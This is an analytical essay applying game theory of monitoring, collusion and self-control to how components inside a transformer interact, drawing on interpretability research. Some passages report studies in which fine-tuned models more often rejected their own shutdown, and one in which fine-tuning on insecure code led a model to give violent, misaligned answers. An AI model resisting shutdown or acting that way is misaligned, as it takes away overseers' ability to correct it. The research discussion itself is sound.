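The text of a rollout often leaves open which component was responsible for a decision. Business partners and cartels have the same difficulty, and game theorists study it under the name of monitoring. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, distinguishes these cases:

- **Perfect monitoring:** every player sees exactly what the others did.
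- **Imperfect public monitoring:** all players see the same noisy signal. For example, several firms each decide how much to produce and then see a single market price, which also depends on demand.
- **Private monitoring:** each player may see a different signal. For example, firms set their own prices, and each sees only its own sales.

### Punishing without knowing who cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members limit output to keep the price high. Each firm could earn more by secretly producing extra, and a low price might mean that one did, or just that demand was weak. So the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without an agreement. They do this for a fixed number of periods, then limit output again. Overproducing makes such a price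 war more likely, and with a suitable trigger price and price war length, the expected loss cancels out the gain.

In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is low. In Green and Porter's numerical example, there is a 2.5% chance in any normal week that the price falls low enough to start a war, and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year. These figures roughly match Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. The firms fight even though they know nobody cheated, because each firm does best by producing more while the others are doing so, and because cheating would be profitable if they ignored price drops caused by low demand.

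The punishment falls on everyone because the price doesn't show who caused the drop. A simpler game of Wolitzky's shows what this costs. Two partners each choose to work or shirk. They get 2 each if both work and nothing if both shirk, while a lone shirker gets 3 and the other partner loses 1. All they see is whether their joint project went well. Suppose this happens 90% of the time when both work and 50% of the time when one shirks. If they can only punish each other jointly, the best average payoff is

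2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.75

Greater patience doesn't raise this figure once the discount factor reaches about 0.59, the minimum for any cooperation here. More patient partners can punish less often, but they lose more from each punishment.

Now suppose each partner has a separate project, which still goes well 90% of the time if they work and 50% if they shirk. A partner whose project goes badly pays the other 2.5. Shirking saves 1 in effort but raises the chance of paying by 40 percentage points, which costs 1 on average, so a partner gains nothing by shirking. The payments cancel out over time, and patient partners can earn the full 2.

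Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this difference into a general condition. For any two players, a deviation by one must produce different probabilities of public outcomes than a deviation by the other. When this condition holds, sufficiently patient players can achieve essentially any feasible result that gives each of them more than the others could hold them to. The single joint project fails the condition, because shirking by either partner lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%.

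Private monitoring creates a further problem. In an example from Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), two partners see independent signals of each other's work. If each is certain that the other is working, a bad signal can only be noise, so neither has a reason to punish it, and shirking goes unpunished. Theorists have found ways around this, such as strategies that keep each player exactly indifferent between working and shirking, though Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable. People seem to manage anyway, since subjects in the laboratory experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* kept up cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring, using different strategies in each.

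### One stream, many writers

At any one position, later components all read the same residual stream, a sum of what earlier ones wrote. Each component reads it through its own weights and may miss what another picks up, so this is closer to private monitoring than to public monitoring, even though they share the stream. The noise in what each one reads is mostly other components' output.

Whether a reader can attribute a change depends on the directions in which components write. Take a stream with just two entries, and suppose the model stops reasoning if they add up to 2 or more. The Brake normally contributes 3. A third component, the Override, can push the other way. The model might carry on checking because the Brake gave way and contributed only 1, or because the Brake held firm and the Override contributed −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the text can be the same. The stream may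 or may not be:

| | Brake gives way | Override outweighs the Brake |
|---|---|---|
| They write to separate entries | (1, 0) + (0, 0) = (1, 0) | (3, 0) + (0, −2) = (3, −2) |
| They write to the same entry | (1, 0) + (0, 0) = (1, 0) | (3, 0) + (−2, 0) = (1, 0) |

When the entries are separate, a head that reads the first one gets 1 in one case and 3 in the other. But no component, whatever its weights, can use this stream to tell the two cases apart if the entry is shared.

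Real components can also write in directions that partly overlap. If the Brake's direction is 10 degrees away from the Override's, only 17% of the Brake's output lies where the Override can't imitate it. A change of 2 in what the Brake writes then leaves a distinctive trace of only 0.35, which a reader has to find among the output of many other components. Wolitzky gives a general limit on what such a trace can support:

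temptation ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of future payoffs]

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the odds of the signals. For a faint trace in random noise, it is proportional to the square of the trace's size. Other things equal, a trace 17% as strong can deter a temptation only about 17% as large.

The components of a large model can't all use separate dimensions of the residual stream. In Llama-3-70B, the 64 heads of a single layer could fill every dimension, leaving none for the other 79 layers. But heads may need very few dimensions to communicate. *Talking Heads* (2024) found pairs of heads in different layers that passed signals through only one or two. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looks for such channels in the weights, counting a writer and a reader as connected when their subspaces align far more closely than expected by chance. A map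 like this can't show which of the messages permitted by the weights a model actually sends.

Attribution depends on whether components write to different subspaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads within one layer and found a very weak tendency for them to read from distinct subspaces but write to slightly less distinct ones. However, heads that attend to the previous token wrote to largely different subspaces. This is thin evidence, but it suggests a later component might be able to tell similar heads apart.

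Even if the Brake had a direction to itself, another component reading that direction would learn only how much the Brake wrote. The Brake might contribute 1 because it conceded, or because its input gave it little reason to push. To tell which, the other component would need to know what the Brake had read, just as the cartel would need to know the state of demand.

### Cancelling, amplifying and filling in

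A later component can respond to an earlier one by amplifying its output, cancelling it, or supplying a replacement. Most of the evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers disable a component and see how the others respond.

Much of the early work used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied "negative" heads, which suppress a word that earlier layers already predict. When researchers disable the name movers, earlier layers predict the name less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, which restores part of the prediction. Two negative heads account for 39% of this self-repair. Other heads act as backups. The name movers' output normally reduces these heads' attention to the name, so without that output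 they attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, and that late feed-forward layers make the model's top prediction less likely. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that this self-repair happens on ordinary text in models of various sizes and families, though it is imperfect.

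Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling all three name movers changes GPT-2's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting margin of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. They ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered once the name movers were disabled. Known backups outranked non-backups 94% of the time. When they disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, this fell to about 40%, with 50% expected by chance. So the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general. This is the best evidence here that a later component's behaviour can depend on which earlier component changed.

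It is tempting to picture the backups noticing a failure and stepping in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing of the sort happens. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers turned their signal down by degrees. Call the strength of the signal λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value the neurons would take for the opposite statement. Within that range, the contribution of a typical later unit to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

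contribution = *own* + *γ* × λ

A unit with *own* = 1 and *γ* = −3 normally contributes −2, so it works against the verdict even when nothing is wrong. It contributes +1 when the signal is neutral and +4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who deleted the signal and looked only at the result would think the unit had begun compensating for the loss, even though its rule had not changed.

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 52 behaved like this one, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Another 16 had a positive *γ* and amplified the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted each unit's response at new strengths with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The size of *γ* also correlated with how closely the unit's reading weights matched the main neurons' writing weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten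 heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail, and they prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues find opposition that is already active. On both accounts, the weights fix how a unit responds to its input, so the disagreement matters less here than it might seem. The evidence for counterweights in the larger models comes from one task and one output token. Strong suppression isn't universal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites an earlier four-layer model in which later components removed about 90% of one head's output, but it found no suppression above the control level in its own models.

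### Within a step and across steps

All of these responses happen within a single step. Some of the heads attend to earlier tokens to find a name, but they correct only the model's current prediction. By the time a counterweight acts, the component it responds to has finished processing that token.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that unfolds over many steps. The researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward an unrelated topic while it was answering a question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the push was still on. It explicitly recovered in this way at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 internal features that seemed to be involved reduced the rate of repeated attempts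 by 25%. The on-topic words the model had just written didn't fully explain why it stayed on topic, so something besides the text may have sustained the recovery.

The researchers, not another component, caused the disturbance. The model recovered despite the disturbance, but its recovery had no effect on it.

### When is a response a punishment?

A counterweight that follows a fixed rule can still be a punishment, since Green and Porter's firms follow a fixed rule too. Their price war is a punishment because the prospect of it leads the firms to hold back output. If the rule were different, they would produce more. Similarly, in a model, the Checker's response punishes the Brake only if the Brake would write something different if the Checker responded differently. Otherwise, the response is only a corrective reflex.

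When the name movers fail, the backups compensate, so the margin changes by only about 11%. If components had incentives at all, this self-repair would act more like insurance than punishment, because a partner who does your work whenever you shirk gives you less reason to work.

Since the weights don't change during a rollout, the Brake can't learn from being cancelled. The Checker's response at token 9,000 can affect the Brake later in the same rollout only if the Brake's weights already make it sensitive to some trace of that response. If the Checker is in a higher layer than the Brake in a standard transformer, that trace has to be in the text. Suppose the Checker cancels the Brake and the model writes "let me check that". The Brake might then push less hard for the next thousand tokens. That would be a response across steps, but it could still be just another reflex, triggered by those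 words whether or not the Checker had cancelled the Brake.

One advantage of frozen weights is that a component can't change how it responds to a signal, whereas a rational partner may explain away a bad signal or be tempted to skip a punishment that would also hurt the punisher. The Checker could therefore carry out a threat reliably, but the Brake could respond to the threat only if training had already shaped it to do so.

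Training could let one component's response change what another does. If training rewards whole rollouts, and the Checker's response makes rollouts go badly when the Brake pushes too hard, the updates may weaken the Brake's push in future rollouts. Training can produce components that correct others. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, heads that suppress a wrongly repeated name developed later than the copying they correct. The suppression would count as a sanction only if it also led the copying heads themselves to copy less.

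One could test whether the Checker's response deters the Brake by training two copies of a model, one with that response disabled throughout, and comparing how hard the Brake pushes in each. If it pushes equally hard in both, the response is not deterring it.

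## Are components lasting players with interests of their own?

Deterrence works only on a player that will still exist when the punishment arrives and has something to lose. Cartel members meet both conditions. It is less clear that the Brake and the Checker do, partly because we don't know what would make either of them the same player at token 9,000 as at token 3,000.

### The weights, the step or the pattern

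Philosophers have asked much the same question about whole models. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread, rather than to the model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare this with several rival proposals. Some of these proposals also apply to components.

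If the Brake is a set of weights, the same player is present at every step. The player that gives way at token 3,000 also receives any gain at token 9,000, so it has no built-in reason to discount that gain. Reputation is harder to explain. It matters when others are unsure what a player is like and learn from its conduct, but the Checker's weights are frozen during a rollout, so they learn nothing. The same weights may also be running in many other conversations at once, and nothing that happens in one reaches the others.

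If the Brake is the activity at a single step, it acts only once. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar view from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that too little connects one step's computation to the next for a lasting mind to span them. A player that acts once can never have a favour returned, so its discount factor is zero unless it cares about its successors. To meet the threshold of 1/2 for fresh draws, it would have to value the next round's player at least half as much as itself, the one after that a quarter as much, and so on.

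Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that attention connects steps far more richly than the transcript does. At the 101st token, Llama-3-70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers. This reply is good when applied to a whole model but weaker when applied to a component, because a component can't read its own earlier output from the cache.

The Brake could also be a recurring pattern of activity, such as a plan. Beckmann and Butlin cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the new line, and attention carried it forward until the line ended in that word. A plan like this lasts as long as the context keeps reactivating it. It would survive a move to another server running the same model,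 but perhaps not a switch to another model halfway through the line.

Even if a pattern, as a player, weighted future and present payoffs equally, it should discount a later round by the chance that it will be gone by then. Suppose a pattern never returns once it disappears. For it to have an even chance of lasting from token 3,000 to token 9,000, its risk of disappearing at each token can be no more than about 1 in 8,700.

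Users can also rewind a conversation. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that this weakens the model's negotiating position, because the user remembers the failed attempts and the model doesn't. Rewinding affects the components of one model more evenly. If a user restarts a rollout from token 2,999, the Brake's concession and the Checker's debt both disappear, and neither component gains an advantage.

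### A persona that lapsed and came back

The best evidence on how long patterns last concerns personas, the characters a model adopts. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. A software fault caused this. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, described Paul only on the first turn of each session. Later turns included the whole conversation but not the description.

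Fraile Navarro tested the fault in an experiment. When the description was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it was present only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure, such as treating Paul as a third party. All ten sessions with just one heartbeat turn showed such signs. But when a conversation with a human that contained many reminders of the agent's persona replaced the heartbeat, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions. Restoring the description partway through a conversation brought back the Paul persona in all five attempts.

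A lapse could also go unnoticed. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents in a control group. (These figures use a revised coding of the answers. The original coding gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

All this time, Paul's past words were still in the conversation, and every later step could attend to them, so the record of a player can outlast the player. If the Brake is a pattern, a rollout could still hold a perfect record of the Brake's concession at token 3,000 when, by token 9,000, the Brake no longer exists to get anything in return.

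Personas can also fade gradually. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models moved from their usual assistant persona during conversations with a simulated user. The models stayed close to it when discussing coding or writing, but drifted far from it when discussing therapy or the nature of AI. A long mathematics problem is more like coding, so a pattern may be somewhat more likely to last through one, although the study tested conversations rather than single rollouts.

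But a persona belongs to the whole model, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that different personas largely share the same circuitry. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who studied a direction in the residual stream that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, while in an "evil" persona it responds strongly to phishing. This suggests that the preference belongs to the persona, and that the same components represent the preferences of whichever persona is active.

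A player's self-concept also affects what it will protect. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues in which the model described itself as its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They removed any stated or implied preference or intention from the dialogues. After training, the models more often rejected proposals to end whatever they had learned to identify with. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. The rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons for things the models had not been trained to identify with.

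A threat that deters one kind of player may therefore not deter another. In Hao and Ho's study, models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% when an unrelated model would. The study tested whole models choosing between options in a described scenario, and nobody has found a self-conception in a single component.

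### Bargaining with tomorrow's self

Research on self-control offers the closest worked-out example of players who replace one another over time. Many people would take a smaller sum today over a larger one in six days, but would choose the larger sum in 16 days over the smaller one in 10. Each day's self wants later selves to be patient but makes an exception for itself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described willpower as a kind of bargaining among these selves, in which a person resists temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones.

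An experiment by Kirby and Guastello supports the idea. They found a pair of sums for which each participant showed this reversal, then offered the choice again and told participants it would come up four more times. Participants remained free to choose either sum each time, but 33% now chose the larger, later one.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain why a lapse today should affect what someone does tomorrow. In their model, people don't know how strong their will is. They find out during a craving but can't later recall how it felt, so they have to infer their willpower from what they did.

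Suppose a smoker faces the same temptation on two successive days. With illustrative numbers, smoking from the morning on is worth 2, abstaining until the afternoon and then giving in is worth 3, and abstaining all day is worth 6 minus a discomfort of 1.4. In the afternoon, that discomfort feels like 2.8 to a strong-willed smoker and 3.5 to a weak-willed one. Abstaining all day therefore feels worth 3.2 to the strong-willed smoker, who does it, and 2.5 to the weak-willed one, who would rather give in and get 3.

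The next morning, temptation makes the first cigarette feel worth 4 instead of 2. The smoker will try to abstain only if at least 62.5% confident of being strong-willed, since 0.625 × 4.6 + 0.375 × 3 = 4. A smoker who remembers lapsing the day before loses that confidence and doesn't try. If the smoker is weak-willed, this brings 2 instead of the 3 that trying would have brought. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.9 today, which is more than the 0.5 by which holding out today falls short of giving in. A weak-willed smoker who starts out confident enough will therefore hold out on the first day.

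This depends on memory. In general, a weak-willed person can resist only if

extra cost of resisting today < δ × λ × (value of trying tomorrow − value of not trying)

where λ is the chance of remembering a lapse. If the smoker remembers only half of all lapses, the right side falls to 0.45, and the smoker gives in.

Part of this carries over to a rollout. The text preserves what the model did but loses most of the reasons, much as the smoker remembers the cigarette but not the craving. Bénabou and Tirole also study a smoker who can't tell whether a past lapse came from weak will or an unusually hard day. A later component has the same difficulty interpreting an apparent concession by the Brake. A model that reads that it skipped a check might also take this as evidence of what sort of problem-solver is writing, and skip the next check too. The lapse would then become a precedent without any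 component keeping track of another.

Bénabou and Tirole considered treating the selves as players in an infinitely repeated game, but objected that such a game has infinitely many equilibria and that the selves could always agree to call off a punishment. In their own model, nobody has to carry out a threat, because a lapse changes what the person believes. For the same reason, a similar effect in a rollout would be more robust than a system of favours and penalties.

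But it would solve a different problem. The model explains how someone keeps a resolution, not how to get the Brake and the Checker to reveal what the tokens and the check are worth. The smoker's selves disagree only about timing, and no second party has private values, so there is no price to set or budget to balance. Some of Ainslie's critics argue that a present act can matter because it predicts later ones, without any bargaining between selves. The smoker on the first afternoon also cares about the next day, while the activity at token 3,000 takes account of token 9,000 only if training has shaped the weights to do so.

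Fear of setting a precedent can also lead to bad decisions. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who lack confidence and can't verify their own excuses may follow rules so rigidly that their behavior becomes compulsive. A language model with the same trouble might check every line of every problem.

### One loss, many heads

Even a lasting player bargains only if its interests differ from those of the other players. A theorem by Chakrabarti and Balachundar suggests that the interests of attention heads, at least under ordinary training, conflict very little.

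Write *L* for the model's average error in predicting its training text and θᵢ for the weights of head *i*. Each head gets a fixed positive share πᵢ of the error, and the shares add up to 1. The head's cost is

*C*ᵢ = πᵢ*L* + (α/2)‖θᵢ‖²

where the second term penalises the head for having large weights. Now define a single quantity for the whole model:

Φ = *L* + (α/2) × Σ ‖θᵢ‖²/πᵢ

If we change only head *i*'s weights, the slope of *C*ᵢ is πᵢ times the slope of *L*, plus αθᵢ. The slope of Φ is the same expression divided by πᵢ. So any small change to a head's own weights that lowers its cost also lowers Φ, and vice versa. Game theorists call a game with this property a weighted potential game. Training that moves downhill on Φ approaches a local form of Nash equilibrium, where, to a first approximation, no head can lower its own cost by slightly adjusting its own weights.

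The theorem assumes very little about heads. The shares can be any positive numbers that add up to 1, so nobody has to measure them, and the same algebra would work for feed-forward blocks or any other way of dividing up the weights. The theorem mainly shows that one can consistently describe heads as wanting nearly the same thing, not that they actually do.

That description removes the conflict behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. In the dispute over checking, the check was worth 0.6 and the tokens 0.4, so checking would leave the model 0.2 better off. Suppose the Brake bears 70% of the model's losses and the Checker 30%. If the Brake signalled that the tokens were worth 0.7, the model would skip the check and lose that 0.2, of which the Brake would bear 0.14. The two still have different information, and the channels between them may be too narrow to share it. But neither has a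 reason to mislead the other, so neither needs an added incentive to be honest.

The weight penalty does leave some room for conflict. Suppose two heads have equal shares, and a new skill would lower *L* by 1 but add 0.6 in penalties for whichever head learned it. Each head's share of the improvement would be only 0.5, less than the penalty, so neither would learn the skill, although together they would be 0.4 better off if one did. This conflict is over which head learns the skill, and it ends before a rollout begins.

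Chakrabarti and Balachundar are more concerned that heads may duplicate each other's work or make the same mistakes at the same time. If two estimates each have an error variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 when the errors are independent but 0.9 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. They argue that the objective each head minimizes doesn't include the harm it does to other heads in these ways. They also prove an upper limit on the resulting inefficiency, which rises as heads overlap more in what they write and in how training adjusts them.

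Some of that inefficiency arises because their standard for the best outcome includes a penalty for redundancy that the training loss, *L*, lacks, though *L* already counts correlated mistakes that worsen predictions. Still, the penalty seems to do some good. When they added penalties for overlap while fine-tuning a model with 0.5 billion parameters, its results on six hallucination tests improved by 8% on average, and its results on five tests of knowledge and language fell by only 0.1%.

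Every move in this game is a weight change during training, not an action during a rollout. Each update follows the current slope of the loss and doesn't depend on how one head affected another a thousand updates earlier. So the theorem describes heads that settle into an arrangement without rewarding or punishing each other.

### Where separate interests could come from

The theorem covers only the training loss on the training data. Two components that never conflicted in training might still push in opposite directions in a new situation. Hao and Ho's results show that training can change behaviour far beyond what the training data covers, since their models learned to answer questions about identity and ended up resisting shutdown.

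Developers also train models for several goals. A model may learn first to predict text, then to give answers that people like, and then to solve problems without rambling. If the developer combines correctness and brevity into one score, the theorem applies to that score. The Brake may contribute most to brevity and the Checker most to correctness, but each still contributes to the combined score. Separate training stages leave more room for divergence, because a component that the last stage hardly changed may still suit the goals of an earlier one.

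Some evidence suggests that trained models contain conflicting tendencies. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, including violent recommendations, to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models fine-tuned on secure code gave none. They argue that training on code couldn't have created opinions about politics or dinner guests, so the tendencies must already have been in the weights and fine-tuning made them active.

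Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives the fullest account of how such tendencies might form. A shard is a piece of decision-making that past rewards have strengthened and certain situations activate. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice develops a tendency to reach for it when some is nearby. On this view, an agent's values are a collection of such tendencies, which compete for control and needn't amount to a desire for reward. Shards also differ from the members of Wentworth's committee, who have fixed preferences and are always present.

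Turner and colleagues later studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and they could partly control where the network went by altering them. The network had learned two goals from a single reward, and those channels served one of them.

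Critics of the idea of subagents often accept that such tendencies exist but doubt that they are strategic. A tendency to reach for juice doesn't plan how to gain more influence over the next decision, and assuming that it does can lead to false predictions. Others expect training to make the pieces cohere, leaving one agent that uses the rest as tools. Defenders reply that no large mind could pass all its memories and considerations through a single bottleneck, so specialised parts will persist. They are probably right, but bargaining requires parts that have goals, and a specialised part can lack them, as a protein-folding program does.

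Reinforcement learning could also make components diverge by giving credit to the wrong ones. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the simplest methods give every token in the rollout the same credit. If the Brake pushed the model to stop early and the answer happened to be right, training strengthens that push whether or not it helped. Such errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, but a limited training run can leave some behind. The Brake may then push too hard, but that miscalibration doesn't give it an interest of its own in stopping early.

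To bargain, a component would have to adjust its behaviour depending on what produces the result it favours. Suppose the Checker normally triggers a check by making the word "Wait" more likely. Researchers could block that word and see whether the Checker starts to promote another route to the same check. If its output stays the same, its behaviour is fixed and it has no means of bargaining.

### Players who cannot walk away

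Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders can refuse a deal. A component can't opt out, because the software runs every attention head at every layer for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which feed-forward blocks process each token, and a selected block can't opt out either.

The closest a component could come to refusing is to write nothing, cancel what others write, or withhold information. In each case it stays in the network and is affected by the result. Unlike a seller, who still has the object after refusing to sell, a head that writes nothing gets whatever the remaining heads produce.

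Going silent would also be a weak threat for many heads. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads that scored lowest on a measure of importance. This raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same number of heads at random raised it to about 38. So the model can still work without a fifth of its heads, though not as well. Even important heads may have little leverage if others can fill in for them, as backup heads do for GPT-2's name-mover heads.

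However, the participation constraint depends on what the refuser can secure, not on how much the refusal hurts anyone else. In the dispute over checking, the model stops unless something makes it continue. The Brake can guarantee that outcome only if no combination of other components can outweigh its push. If so, it has a veto like those in Wentworth's committee, and the constraint applies to it as it would to any seller. Otherwise, neither the constraint nor the impossibility result applies, because traders who must take part can reach efficient deals in a single round.

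Even then, something has to run the scheme that produces those deals. The payment rule for compulsory trade leaves some traders worse off, and a Brake in that position couldn't opt out. The rule also requires money, which components lack unless training has given them a substitute, such as a limited budget of influence over the output. If the components do share one loss, they don't need the payments.

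If the players are patterns, something like exit becomes possible again, because a plan or persona can drop out at token 3,000 and reappear at token 9,000. Unlike Garrett's traders, who hold out by delaying when they join, a pattern doesn't choose when to lapse. But if later components treat a returning pattern as a newcomer, they can't exclude it for what it did before, so the threat of exclusion that persuades patient traders to accept a bad round wouldn't work.

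## How many rounds does one long rollout contain?

In the dispute over checking, the Brake gave way at token 3,000 and the dispute came up again at token 9,000. The model took 6,000 steps in between, but a rollout may contain far fewer rounds than steps. A round is an occasion on which players choose, receive payoffs and can learn what the others did. Even then, more rounds help little unless the players' private information changes from one to the next.

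### Meeting more often and caring more

A discount factor can be close to 1 because the players care a lot about the future, or because they meet so often that the next round is only moments away. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that these can have different effects. A supplier and a customer who trade daily instead of monthly barely discount the next deal. But a supplier whose costs are high today will probably have high costs tomorrow too, and may face weeks of bad rounds, so it won't pay much to join.

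Their renewal model makes this exact. After each round, the buyer draws a new value with probability ρ_B and otherwise keeps the old one. The seller draws a new cost with probability ρ_S. Consider the most pessimistic buyer, who starts with the lowest possible value. After *t* rounds, this buyer is still stuck there with probability (1 − ρ_B)ᵗ and has otherwise returned to ordinary prospects. If the rounds go on forever, and values and costs have the same range, the buyer expects this share of the ordinary gains:

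δρ_B / (1 − δ + δρ_B)

The most pessimistic seller expects the same with ρ_S in place of ρ_B. Efficient trade requires the worst-case expectations to cover the ordinary expectation, so the two shares must add up to at least 1. This simplifies to

√(ρ_B × ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

With fresh draws in every round, both probabilities are 1 and the familiar threshold of δ = 1/2 returns.

As the rounds get shorter, the discount per round shrinks, but so does the chance of a new draw. In the limit, the condition is that the geometric mean of the two renewal rates is at least the discount rate. These are all rates per unit of time, so the condition doesn't depend on the length of a round.

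Suppose the buyer's value changes every 250 tokens on average and the seller's cost every 4,000. The geometric mean of the two rates is one change per 1,000 tokens, or 0.1% per token. If traders discount the future by 0.05% per token, they can trade efficiently when the rounds are short enough, but if they discount it by 0.2%, they can't, even if every token is a round.

### A rollout of fixed length

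There is no obvious reason for the end of a rollout to matter less than the beginning, so a fixed number of equally weighted rounds may be a better model than infinitely many discounted ones. Skrzypacz and Toikka don't work out the renewal model for a fixed number of rounds, so the calculation here is an addition to theirs, but it follows from their inequality in a few lines.

Let there be *N* rounds, and let *r* be each player's chance of a fresh draw from one round to the next. Values and costs again have the same range. After *t* rounds, the most pessimistic player has recovered ordinary prospects with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Averaged over all *N* rounds, starting from *t* = 0, that player expects this share of the ordinary gains:

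1 − [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] / (*N* × *r*)

Two such shares must add up to at least 1, which gives

*N* × *r* ≥ 2 × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ]

| Chance of a fresh draw per round (*r*) | Rounds needed (*N*) | *N* × *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,595 | 1.595 |

The last column is roughly the number of redraws each player can expect, which approaches about 1.59 as the number of rounds grows. When *r* is 0.01 and there are only 100 rounds, each pessimist expects 37% of the ordinary gains, so their fees cover 73% of the cost and an outsider would have to pay the rest.

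Dividing the rollout into more rounds hardly helps. If we divide 10,000 tokens into ten rounds, each player's information must change at least once every 5,400 tokens on average. If every token is a round, it must change at least once every 6,300 tokens on average, so having a thousand times as many rounds relaxes the requirement by about a sixth.

So it matters how often the Brake's and the Checker's information changes. The chance that an answer is wrong probably changes whenever the model moves on to a new part of the problem, while what the tokens would be worth later may stay much the same for most of the rollout. Nobody has measured how often either one changes.

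### Information that stays put

If *r* is zero for either player, in the worst case that player never gains anything. The one-shot impossibility then applies however long the rollout is, even if the other player changes frequently.

Information fixed in the weights is like this, because no token changes how strongly training has disposed the Brake to favour stopping. But this disposition may not be private in any useful sense, since the Checker's weights developed alongside the Brake's and may already allow for it. Facts that hold for a whole rollout but differ between rollouts are a bigger problem. For example, the Brake might detect from the prompt that space will be tight throughout. Training can't build that fact into the Checker in advance, and the Brake's information doesn't change before the rollout ends.

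Skrzypacz and Toikka consider players who privately know how persistent their own values are. Efficiency then depends on the most persistent process a player *might* have, so the mere possibility of permanent values can affect it, even if that player's actual values change quickly.

They also study values that drift instead of jumping and follow bell-curve distributions with no lower or upper limit. Efficient voluntary trade then needs a subsidy equal to the entire gain from trade, whatever the discount rate, because some players' values start so far out that they take arbitrarily long to drift back. Without a subsidy, the best rule skips only the deals whose gain falls below a threshold. That threshold shrinks every round as the starting information goes out of date, so most of the lost deals are early ones.

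Some kinds of dependence between rounds help. In one of their examples, a buyer with value *v* in the first of two rounds has value 1 − *v* in the second, and a seller with cost *c* has cost 1 − *c*, so a bad first round guarantees a good second one. The most pessimistic buyer and seller are now those in the middle, at 1/2, who each expect 1/8 per round. Together they expect 1/4, well above the 1/6 needed. With independent draws, two equally weighted rounds only just suffice.

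### When nobody knows which round is last

Most rollouts don't have a set length. If a rollout stops with probability *h* after each round, players should treat it like an endless one with a discount factor of 1 − *h*. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe this reading of the discount factor. The renewal condition becomes

*r* ≥ *h*/(1 − *h*)

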